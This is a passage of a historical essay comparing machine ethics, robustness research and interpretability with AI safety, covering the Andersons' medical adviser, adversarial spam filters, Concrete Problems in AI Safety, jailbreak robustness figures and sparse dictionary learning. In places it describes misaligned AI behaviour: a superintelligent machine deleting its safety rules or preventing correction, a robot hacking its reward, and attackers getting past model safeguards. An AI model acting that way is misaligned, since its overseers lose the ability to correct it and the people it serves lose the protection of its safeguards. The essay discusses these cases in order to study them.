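From four of the 18 possible cases, the program found a rule that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands it and makes it without pressure, severe pain or irrational fear. Three invented patients show how the rule works.

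| What the patient refuses, and why | Fully autonomous? | Result of accepting | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of a lifelong religious belief | Yes | Severe harm | Accept |
| The same antibiotic, because he wrongly thinks it is addictive | No | Severe harm | Try again |
| A cream that would clear a rash a day sooner, because of a false rumour | No | No harm, small benefit lost | Accept |

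The program can explain its advice by pointing to the rule, which Guarini's network could not do. But it leaves much of the moral judgement to the person who enters the scores, who has to decide, for example, whether a patient's fear is irrational.

### Who had read whom

Wallach and Allen knew about Friendly AI before their book, *Moral Machines*, came out. In an article adapted from a December 2008 talk, Wallach (2010) lists "friendly AI" as one of the names of the field the book covers. The book's last chapter begins with the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and the difficulty of ensuring that such machines are friendly to people.

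Wallach also read out the chapter's opening, in which he and Allen themselves complain that articles on building moral decision-making into machines were a "drop in the proverbial bucket" beside the "flood of writing" on speculative futures. The machine ethicists felt outnumbered by futurists while the Singularity Institute thought almost nobody was working on its problem. Both could be right, because they were counting different things. The speculative writing included predictions about uploaded minds and debates about robots' legal rights, and little of it would have helped anyone design a Friendly AI.

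People on the Institute's side had also found the field of machine ethics. Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin researcher concerned about superintelligence, submitted a paper to the 2005 symposium, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, calling for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines (Hibbard, 2005). In 2009 Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton presented two papers on machine ethics for the Institute at a conference in Tokyo. A blog review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) called the book "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI".

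Allen and Wallach answered this kind of criticism in a later chapter, quoted in the LessWrong post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI*. They described "two separate groups" that had formed around different expectations of how far AI would advance, named the Institute as the leading example of one, and said they would encourage collaboration. The post's verdict on the reply was "Meh. Not much to this." An Alignment Forum wiki entry at one point called the two fields "presently disjoint", though it mentioned informal efforts to connect them. It listed as one obstacle some machine ethicists' belief in a universally valid morality.

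So each group knew of the other by 2009 at the latest. Their different vocabularies were not much of a barrier. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) described a decade-long boom in research on ethics for machines and listed the names it went by, including robot ethics and machine morality. It is less clear what Yudkowsky knew of this research when he published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, a year after the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser.

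### Why the Institute expected the methods to fail

The Institute's first criticism was mild. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that machine ethicists usually had in mind agents that were less autonomous than people, operated within human society, and could be improved by humans step by step. They agreed that these assumptions fit the near future well and made the problem much easier. If a care robot nags its patients, somebody will notice and change the next model. But the assumptions need not hold for a machine at or above human level, which may prevent people from changing it.

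Their other paper, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), was about utilitarianism and related theories, which judge actions by their results. A programmer who picks such a theory still has to settle many "free variables", points on which people's intuitions conflict. For example, a machine meant to maximise pleasure needs an account of which experiences count and how much. Shulman and colleagues also compared a machine that implements a theory with a person who professes it. The person has other motives, such as loyalty and disgust, and will probably stop before carrying the theory to an appalling conclusion.

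Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, took this much further by imagining a genie that will permanently enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. It is powerful enough to find methods nobody has thought of and follows the theory's wording without common sense. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills space with tiny minds that repeat the most pleasant possible experience. If told to minimise human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, since that is easier than giving billions of people what they now want.

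Muehlhauser and Helm argued that adding rules does not help much. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, they obstruct those goals, and the machine will try to delete them or build another machine without them. If the rules are part of the goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Learning from cases also fails, they argued, because a machine may learn a coincidence in its ethical examples. They retold a much-repeated story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks and found it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. A superintelligent machine will also create situations unlike any of its examples.

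The medical adviser illustrates the last point. All 18 of its cases offered the same two actions. A superintelligent nurse might have a third, such as altering the patient's brain so that he consents, and a rule learned from those cases gives no guidance about that. Yet Muehlhauser and Helm never examined the theory behind the adviser. They listed the Andersons' system of overridable duties among a dozen or so theories they lacked space to consider, and invited readers to test those theories against a superintelligent machine themselves.

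The claim that a machine would take its instructions literally now looks like the weakest part of the argument. A present-day language model asked to reduce suffering will not usually propose killing everyone, because it has learned from human writing what people mean by such a request. Muehlhauser and Helm could correctly answer that a system can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it. But that reply shifts the difficulty away from defining moral terms, the subject of most of their examples.

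Their own proposal was to give the machine the values people would have under better conditions. If Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, a machine that gives her cake may be failing her. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004 that the first self-improving AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster. Muehlhauser and Helm placed this idea in a family of philosophical theories dating to at least 1979. In this case, the Institute had found parallel work and built on it. Muehlhauser and Helm left open whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether the machine would keep them as it improved itself.

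### Why machine ethicists set superintelligence aside

One reason the two groups stayed apart was doubt about the forecast. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) called himself "skeptical about the Singularity" and thought that Friendly AI would need considerable progress in several areas of science. He accused AI enthusiasts of underestimating what general intelligence would take.

In their reply to critics, Allen and Wallach agreed that if the Institute's research produced a method for keeping an advanced AI's goals stable, it would be valuable for artificial moral agents, their term for machines that make moral decisions. But they doubted that anyone could yet say whether such a method was possible, or which other technologies had to come first. They therefore thought that discussing its use was speculation, as was discussing machine learning that could teach a machine morality.

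Meanwhile, simpler machines were already making decisions that affected people. Wallach and Allen argued that engineers should give them "functional morality", the ability to notice morally important features of a situation and respond acceptably, without waiting to find out whether a machine can be a full moral agent. They thought a machine might make good moral decisions without being responsible for them, just as it can win at chess without deserving credit. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the difficulty that meeting a low standard for functional morality hardly counts as having an ethics, while perhaps no machine meets a high one.

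Some people close to the field doubted that machines should be given principles. Commenting on Allen's essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that a wise person judges each case without applying general rules, and that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that follows moral principles in the right way. He thought neural networks might learn from cases under guidance, as children do. One machine could then pass its trained skill directly to another, which people cannot do. Developers now routinely copy trained networks. Allen agreed with much of Dancy's argument but wanted to keep principles as rules of thumb.

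The Andersons did discuss the fear that a machine might behave ethically at first and later turn to serving itself. They suspected that people were generalising from human behaviour, since evolution may have made humans selfish, whereas engineers could build a machine without that tendency. But the Institute's argument, like Bostrom's paperclip example, doesn't depend on selfishness, so the Andersons' answer was inadequate, and published work had explained why by 2008.

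### Choosing values and making a system keep them

The two groups' disagreement is easier to judge if we separate choosing the values a machine should have from instilling them, which includes keeping them in place while the machine learns or rewrites itself. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie has perfectly instilled values but causes a catastrophe because somebody chose them badly. A machine may also come out of training with different values from the well-chosen ones its designers intended.

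Both groups were trying to decide what values a machine should have, and most of Muehlhauser and Helm's criticism concerns this problem. Like machine ethicists, they asked which moral theory a machine could safely follow and how to handle conflicts between people's desires. The two groups differed in how good an answer they needed. A rule that works in 18 cases may be good enough for a program that gives advice its user can ignore, but it is nowhere near good enough for a machine that nobody can stop.

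The problem of instilling values in a machine that changes itself concerned the Institute but was hardly an issue in machine ethics. Yampolskiy and Fox asked for systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain", even as they improve themselves. The medical adviser had no goals of its own and could not rewrite anything, so the question did not arise there. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello worked on a simpler version. They proposed using formal logic to prove that a robot takes only permissible actions, without committing themselves to any particular view of what is permissible. Like most verification work, the proposal assumed that the program would stay as its designers had written it. Muehlhauser and Helm cited an earlier paper by the same three to support their own claim that a safe machine's goals must be explicit.

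The Institute therefore had good reason to think that no machine ethics system would make a superintelligent AI safe. It had less reason to treat machine ethics as a separate field, because half of the Institute's own problem was that field's main subject. Machine ethicists were reasonably sceptical in 2009 about the timing of superintelligence, but they did not thereby address the argument about what would happen if it arrived.

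### The same questions in 2025 and 2026

Companies now train language models partly on people's ratings, so they have to decide whose ratings to use and what to do when raters disagree. A developer that also writes down principles for the model to follow is using what Wallach and Allen classify as a hybrid design. In 2011, an engineer commenting on Allen's essay predicted that company lawyers and publicists would settle such moral questions, and that philosophers would have no say.

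Much recent alignment research is about these choices. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that the usual training methods aim at average preferences and so obscure legitimate differences. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses who has the authority to choose a system's values, and in which contexts. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as a target. It proposes that every model should be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, with room for different values above that minimum. It also discusses the limits of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

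Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, explain why collecting preferences does not avoid moral theory. Somebody must still decide who has a say, how to measure what they want and how to combine the results. One of their examples is a program that decides whether to remove a post containing the famous photograph of a naked child injured by napalm in Vietnam. If six of ten users mildly prefer removing it (a strength of 1 each) and four strongly prefer keeping it (a strength of 3 each), a majority vote removes the photograph, but adding up the strengths keeps it, by 12 to 6. Whoever picks the method therefore decides the outcome. The Andersons had the same difficulty combining duties that Baum and Slavkovik describe in combining people's preferences.

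Baum and Slavkovik cite both the Andersons and Wallach and Allen. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite them too in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, presented in June 2025, but still call machine ethics and alignment "disparate research fields" and judge alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". They say alignment researchers mostly take their ideas about values from political philosophy and theories of voting, because moral philosophers cannot agree on a theory. Slavkovik co-wrote both papers, so together they are poor evidence of how widely alignment researchers read work on machine ethics.

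Other papers show a few more signs of contact. *MoralityGym* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle moral conflicts, cites both machine ethics research and the medical textbook that supplied the Andersons' duties. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists several works on artificial moral agents. However, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines how the most-cited alignment papers treat values. The study began on the assumption that all papers on "value alignment" would engage with human values, and later had to add a question about whether each one did.

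The idea of a machine with its own moral judgement has also returned, along with the old objection to it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers building artificial moral agents as one route to alignment and finds it unrealistic for now, partly because researchers disagree about whether current systems are agents at all. It adds that even a genuine moral agent might not share human values, especially if it were autonomous. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, by contrast, Marcus Arvan treats alignment and human control of AI as problems within machine ethics. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that alignment researchers do not think of themselves as designing artificial moral agents, although a machine ethicist would say that any machine aligned with human values is one.

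## Machine learning research on robustness

A machine with well-chosen values can still do harm if it misreads its situation. By 2013, statisticians had spent more than a decade studying how systems behave on unusual inputs, and computer security researchers had spent almost as long studying inputs deliberately chosen to make a system fail. Many machine learning researchers then overlooked the security work, although some of it had appeared at their own conferences.

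### When the data change

Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition before he turned to AI safety. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, he described recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms but terribly on accented or noisy speech. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, points out that such a recogniser is often highly confident in its wrong answers. This overconfidence gives people no reason to check those answers, whereas a program that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could ask a person for help.

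The simplest kind of distribution shift is covariate shift. Let *x* be an input, such as a recording, and *y* the right answer, here the words spoken. Write p₀ for the distribution of the training data and p\* for the distribution the model meets in use. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between input and answer stays the same:

p₀(x) ≠ p\*(x), but p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)

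A given recording has the same correct transcript in the laboratory and in a car. The car just supplies more noisy recordings. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a remedy, which is to count each training example in proportion to

w(x) = p\*(x) / p₀(x)

An input that is five times as common in use as in training gets a weight of five. With these weights, developers can estimate how a model will perform in its new setting, or retrain it to do better there.

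Suppose a company tests its recogniser on 1,000 recordings, of which 900 are clean and 100 noisy. The recogniser gets 4% of the clean ones and 30% of the noisy ones wrong, so its overall error rate is 6.6%. In customers' cars, half of all recordings are noisy. The weights are

w(clean) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

w(noisy) = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

and the weighted error rate is

(900 × 0.56 × 0.04 + 100 × 5 × 0.30) / 1,000 ≈ 17%

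Without having to transcribe any recordings from cars, the company has learned that its product will fail more than twice as often as the plain test suggested.

Now suppose that only one of the 1,000 test recordings is noisy. Its weight is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, so it counts for as much as the other 999 together. If the recogniser gets that recording right, the estimated error rate is 2%, and if not, it is 52%. The true rate is still 17%. A standard way to measure this loss of precision is to square the sum of the weights and divide by the sum of their squares, which gives roughly the number of unweighted recordings needed for an equally precise estimate.

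| Noisy recordings in the test | Weight of each | The 1,000 recordings are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |

With no noisy recordings, p₀ is zero for half of the audio the recogniser will process, and the ratio is undefined. The calculation would still return an error rate of 2%, and that estimate would appear stable.

The method therefore works for modest changes and fails when the two distributions barely overlap. Amodei and colleagues note this, and add that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without correct answers from the new setting. A system that relies on the assumption may fail without warning.

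In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm retold the story of a neural network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. This is a case of missing overlap. If every photograph of a tank showed the same weather, no weighting of those photographs could have corrected the network. Importance weights would also fail in the new situations that Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superintelligent machine to create, so someone at the Institute who knew Shimodaira's method could reasonably have set it aside. The retelling shows that the Institute knew about the phenomenon by then, but not whether anyone there had read the statistical research.

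Other statistical work was harder to set aside, because it dealt with detecting errors without knowing the right answers. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers from their answers alone. In the simplest case, two equally accurate observers answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who knows that they do better than chance can work backwards from 82% agreement to 90% accuracy. Amodei and colleagues thought methods of this kind might cope with very large shifts, since the aim is only to detect that a model is doing badly. But the observers have to err independently, and two networks that learned from the same photographs of tanks would probably make the same mistake.

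Economists had also been developing relevant tools since 1949. These tools estimate a relationship while relying on only part of a model, for instance without assuming a particular distribution for the random noise. Amodei and colleagues found that machine learning researchers had made little use of them.

### Spam filters and a wrong starting date

An early spam filter might give each word a weight and add up the weights in a message. Suppose "prize" adds 3 points, "free" adds 2, "minutes" subtracts 2, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 4. A message offering a free prize scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer also mentions the minutes of a meeting, the score drops to 3 and the message gets through.

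Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied this weakness in 2004. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls their paper the first in adversarial machine learning, the study of how an opponent can make a learning system fail. Dalvi's group also proposed repeatedly retraining the spam filter on simulated attacks as a defence. Other researchers spread a filter's weights more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

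Over the next decade the field acquired workshops, a classification of attacks and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Biggio and Roli trace it as follows:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues show how spammers can evade a simple filter |
| 2006 | Marco Barreno and colleagues ask whether machine learning can be secure, and separate attacks on the training data from attacks on the finished system |
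| 2007 | NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosts a workshop on the subject |
| 2008 | Blaine Nelson and colleagues show that a spammer can corrupt a filter through the messages it learns from |
| 2013 | Battista Biggio and colleagues defeat more complex classifiers, including neural networks |
| 2014 | Christian Szegedy and colleagues show that deep networks misclassify images after changes too small for people to see |
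| 2017 | AISec, a workshop on AI and security, holds its tenth meeting |

The image paper, which had first circulated in December 2013, made the subject famous. More than 150 papers followed in 2016 and 2017 alone, many of them written as if the field had begun in 2014. Biggio and Roli call this the "primary misconception" about the field and cite eleven papers from computer security and computer vision that implicitly accept the 2014 date. Their evidence shows that the mistake was common, but they did not count how many papers got the date right, so the share that got it wrong is not known from their work.

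Biggio was also defending his own priority, since his 2013 paper was among those that newcomers overlooked. But anyone can check the dates of the workshops and papers, and Biggio and Roli are fair to Szegedy's group, describing its discovery as parallel to Biggio's and reached from a different starting point. Biggio's group wanted to know how criminals could get malicious files past a detector, while Szegedy's group was trying to understand what image networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. Szegedy's group expected to have to change the background or the shape of an object, and was surprised that changes nobody could see were enough.

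The different starting points led to different tests. Researchers who followed Szegedy kept looking for tiny changes. A spammer doesn't care whether a change is tiny as long as the message arrives, so the security researchers tested systems against the strongest attack that the circumstances allowed. In 2016 and 2017 several groups published defences that held against tiny changes, and others soon broke them with stronger attacks. One of these defences, distillation, was broken by an approach that Biggio's group had already discussed in 2013, so its designers could have tried that approach before they published.

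The two groups also used different terms, "evasion attacks" among security researchers and "adversarial examples" among the newcomers, so a search for one could easily miss papers that used the other. Yet both groups worked in the same discipline, had much the same training, and could easily get most of each other's papers online. The early AI safety community had less contact with academic computer science, so its members probably did no better at finding related work.

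The research on junk mail was relevant to AI safety because an AI that learns from a reward model is in a similar position to a spammer. Any behaviour that earns a high score counts as success, even if the reward model has scored it wrongly. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a learned reward function may be open to this kind of failure. Unlike a spammer, though, an AI in training may find these errors without intending to deceive.

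### A literature search that worked

In Conn's transcript, Amodei describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* began. He was worried about several ways in which learning systems could go wrong, so he did "what any researcher does" and looked through the machine learning literature. He found a fair amount of work, spread across parts of the literature that were "not very much related to one another". Much of it was old, and many papers each dealt with a particular application. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems he could build and test.

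"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and five co-authors, sorts possible accidents by where the design goes wrong. The goal may be wrong, it may be right but impractical to check often, or the system may behave badly because it hasn't yet learned enough. The paper divides these into five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier work they drew on |
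|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | An informal 2012 proposal for "low impact" agents; measures of an agent's influence from information theory |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own reward; studies of online advertising; economics |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object | Methods for learning from few or approximate labels; hierarchical reinforcement learning, from 1993 |
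| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket | Two review articles and a sizable literature, "arguably the most studied" of the five |
| Distributional shift | Use factory chemicals in an office | Statistics, anomaly detection and econometrics |

AI safety researchers found that other fields had already encountered reward hacking under several names. Economists knew it as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Clean offices tend to use a lot of cleaning fluid, for example, but a robot rewarded for using the fluid may pour it down the drain. Advertising researchers had encountered a version in which a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Engineers using simulated evolution to design a timekeeping circuit had ended up with a radio that picked up regular signals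 from a nearby computer.

Amodei and colleagues also examined whether the older ideas would work. For side effects, they considered "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions can pass into its future surroundings. Other researchers had used it to make agents seek influence, and a safety researcher might instead use it to penalise influence. But if an agent can press a button that cuts off power to a million homes, that choice counts as only one bit, like any other yes-or-no choice. An agent penalised for influence might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues handled this *found but discounted* idea properly, because they gave reasons that a reader can check.

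The paper then names other communities that had thought about AI safety. These include engineers who verify systems like aircraft collision avoidance, and what it calls the futurist community, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, whose work it cites and describes as more philosophical. It also mentions earlier calls for safety research, such as Weld and Etzioni's from 1994, and points to related research on privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy. The reference list has 170 entries.

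Headcounts from the same years in practice included only people who said they were working on AI safety. Amodei and colleagues instead started with a list of failures and looked for anyone who had studied each one. Their method readily finds econometricians, whom a headcount would never include. A year later, Farquhar still left people who worked on such problems "for other reasons" out of his total for the field, although many of their names were by then listed in the paper's references.

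Even so, the search was incomplete. The references include a 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues on the security of machine learning, but not the spam-filter papers of 2004 or Biggio's paper of 2013. Following the references in Barreno's survey would probably have led to the spam-filter papers. Gordon's work on agents that learn is also missing, as is the work of the machine ethicists Wallach, Allen and the Andersons.

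The search partly supported the community's view. Amodei and colleagues found comparatively little work on side effects and reward hacking. They suggested that this was because side effects matter mainly in complicated environments, and because an agent has to be fairly sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. Until recently, there had been few such agents to study. These two problems were also the closest to Bostrom's paperclip factory, so the literature was thinnest on the problems that most worried the early AI safety community. Amodei told Seth Baum in an interview that, at least until a year earlier, too few machine learning researchers had been thinking about such issues.

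The people who made the search were unusually well placed to do it. They knew the vocabulary of machine learning, and they knew what the AI safety community feared because Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 and Christiano had worked for MIRI. According to Amodei, both sides liked the result. Oren Etzioni, by then a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Etzioni had raised some of those questions himself in the 1994 paper.

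### Would companies have done the work anyway?

People can want a speech recogniser that works in a car without believing in superintelligence. In 2017 Jeff Kaufman, who was looking into AI risk for a series of blog posts, suggested to Amodei that if companies need robust products, they will pay for research on robustness, and a donor who wants to make AI safer should perhaps spend the money elsewhere.

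As summarised in Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei replied that companies will tend to invest too little in safety and transparency because this research is difficult and, though it has short-run benefits, its long-run benefits are larger. He added that there were far more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on their interests. He thought the risk would be greatest if very capable AI came soon, because work on goals would have less time to catch up with the rest of the field.

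In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) accepted that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but argued more specifically that those reasons seldom extend to rare and extreme events outside anyone's experience. For example, a self-driving car has to recognise stop signs, and nearly all of them look alike. But a few are tilted or partly hidden, some are printed on shirts, and sometimes a traffic officer is holding one upside down and drivers should ignore it. A car that handles only the ordinary signs can still give an impressive demonstration, but misreading an unusual one can kill somebody, and each unusual case is so rare that a company may never have seen it.

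A company might leave such a case alone even after finding it, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a fault will cause a $10 billion disaster once in a billion uses, an expected loss of $10 per use. For a company worth $1 billion, the expected loss is only $1 per use. A repair costing $5 per use would benefit the public but lose the company money. A regulator could require the repair, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that regulators would act in time, because strict rules usually follow a catastrophe. They gave the example of Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

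The history of spam supports both sides of the argument. Spam annoyed customers every day, and defenders responded quickly. Spammers began hiding text inside images in 2005, and filters that could handle images followed soon after the flood of image spam in 2006 and 2007. But defenders were responding to attacks that had already happened, and Biggio and Roli point out that this approach cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before. Defenders could learn from their mistakes because one more unwanted message does little harm, whereas Yudkowsky and others feared a first failure that would leave nobody able to correct it.

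Commercial incentives explain much of the research that the community overlooked, but they are a poor reason to expect that research to cover the worst case that concerned the community.

### How well leading models hold up

Evidence from today's language models complicates the argument. These models have safeguards meant to stop them from helping with crimes such as building weapons, and several organisations test whether people can get round them. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the best safeguards had improved a great deal. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat those of one leading model and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later.

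The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort a company had put into them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to misuse. This gives little support to the idea that robustness will come as a by-product of better AI.

The AI Security Institute also found that companies had defended their models much better against biological misuse than against most other kinds. This counts against the strongest form of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because a biological attack is the sort of rare disaster they expected companies to neglect. But profit may not explain this. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose safeguards the institute describes, and he was worried about such risks long before he had a product to sell.

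Results in 2026 were just as uneven. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models in July. Two withstood every attack tested, while the other two failed at small cost, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest. Competitors were already using defences against every weakness the testers found. If all four companies faced similar commercial pressure, it was not enough to make them all adopt known solutions.

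By November, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against one new leading model and 5.7% against another, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates are low, but a determined person can try more than once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that pre-release tests regularly miss failures that appear later, so a good result gives only partial assurance.

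The research problem remains open. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues wrote that even the "toy" version, in which an attacker may change an image only slightly, was still largely unsolved after a decade. They thought language models had made the problem harder. Researchers could agree on what counted as a small change to an image and a wrong answer, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply, and an attacker can type anything. A model that refused every request would pass a test that measured only refusals, so the safety index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

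Outsiders may also find fewer of the mistakes than they used to. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers broke more than 50 published defences for earlier systems by designing attacks specifically against them. Testing a large language model this way costs much more, and many people who might do it lack the money or a reason to try.

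## Interpretability and AI ethics: whether the separation continued after 2020

By 2020 AI safety researchers were publishing at the main machine learning conferences and working at leading AI companies and universities. If the early community overlooked other people's work because it was small and mostly outside academia, this should have happened less often from then on. But researchers have since complained about two further divides, one within interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and one between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with issues such as bias, privacy and accountability.

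### Two groups studying language models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of the first divide. Both belong to the older of the two groups, which comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers were publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the field's most popular, and in 2020 their main conference gave interpretability its own track.

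That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a project on networks that recognise images. Most interpretability research on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Olah wanted to work out the algorithm inside the network, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. This was new for images, but in 2021 the project moved to Anthropic and to language models, where, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its goals and methods continued those of an existing field.

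Many of the people who joined this newer group had no background in NLP, or even in machine learning. They often joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers, so many NLP researchers did not know the group existed. Popular guides for newcomers began their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022, so the newer group in turn missed earlier NLP research.

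When the newer group started publishing at conferences, some members of the older one objected. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations ignored about five years of work on the subject. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal values to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether a word is a verb.

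In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer group, mistakenly credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe are on one side of this dispute, but anyone can check the dates. They also credit the newer group with most of the field's recent growth and some real discoveries. For instance, earlier researchers had described single components of language models that behaved predictably, and Olah's colleagues explained how pairs of these components work together.

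### An alleged rediscovery, step by step

Sparse dictionary learning became the newer group's most popular method in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had long been interested in it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem that the method addresses with a neuron from a small language model. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so nobody can say what it stands for. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If this is right, researchers need a dictionary of these combinations and a way to write any state of the model as a sum of a few entries.

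Suppose a model has two neurons and the dictionary has three entries: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' values are 1.2 and 1.6. This state could be 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of B, or it could be 2 of C, and both are exactly right. With three unknown amounts and only two measurements, there will always be many answers. Dictionary learning chooses between them by minimising

reconstruction error + α × (sum of the amounts)

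where α sets how strongly the method prefers small totals. Both errors here are zero and the totals are 2.8 and 2, so the method chooses C.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this idea in 1997 to study the brain's visual cortex. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. They found that the meanings of an ambiguous word lie "in linear superposition" in its vector. The vector for "apple", for example, contains some "fruit", some "dessert" and some "mobile & IT". They described each word with five entries from a dictionary of about 2,000. According to the summary in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), they reported that the result captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native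 speaker does.

Five years later, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT, a Google language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Olshausen was a co-author. The table compares their procedure with the one Anthropic's researchers used in 2023.

| Step | Yun and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect internal states | From all 12 layers of BERT | From the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, 8 billion samples |
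| Write each state as a sum | A few dictionary entries, plus noise | A few dictionary entries, plus a constant |
| Find the amounts | Search for the best amounts for each state | Train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to compute them in one pass |
| Interpret an entry | Read the texts where it is strongest | Read the texts, and check how the entry affects the model's output |

Bricken and colleagues write that the decomposition in the second step "is not new". Their main change was in the third step. They had tried several classic search methods but preferred a sparse autoencoder because it can handle far more data and is about as powerful as the model's own layers. A more elaborate search might recover features that the model itself cannot use.

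Both methods produced entries that people could interpret. One of Yun and colleagues' entries responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left Italy", and hardly at all to its other meanings. Used alone, it picked out the verbs about as accurately as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and found an entry that responded to Arabic script. When they trained a second model from a different random starting point, similar entries appeared. The median correlation between an entry and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

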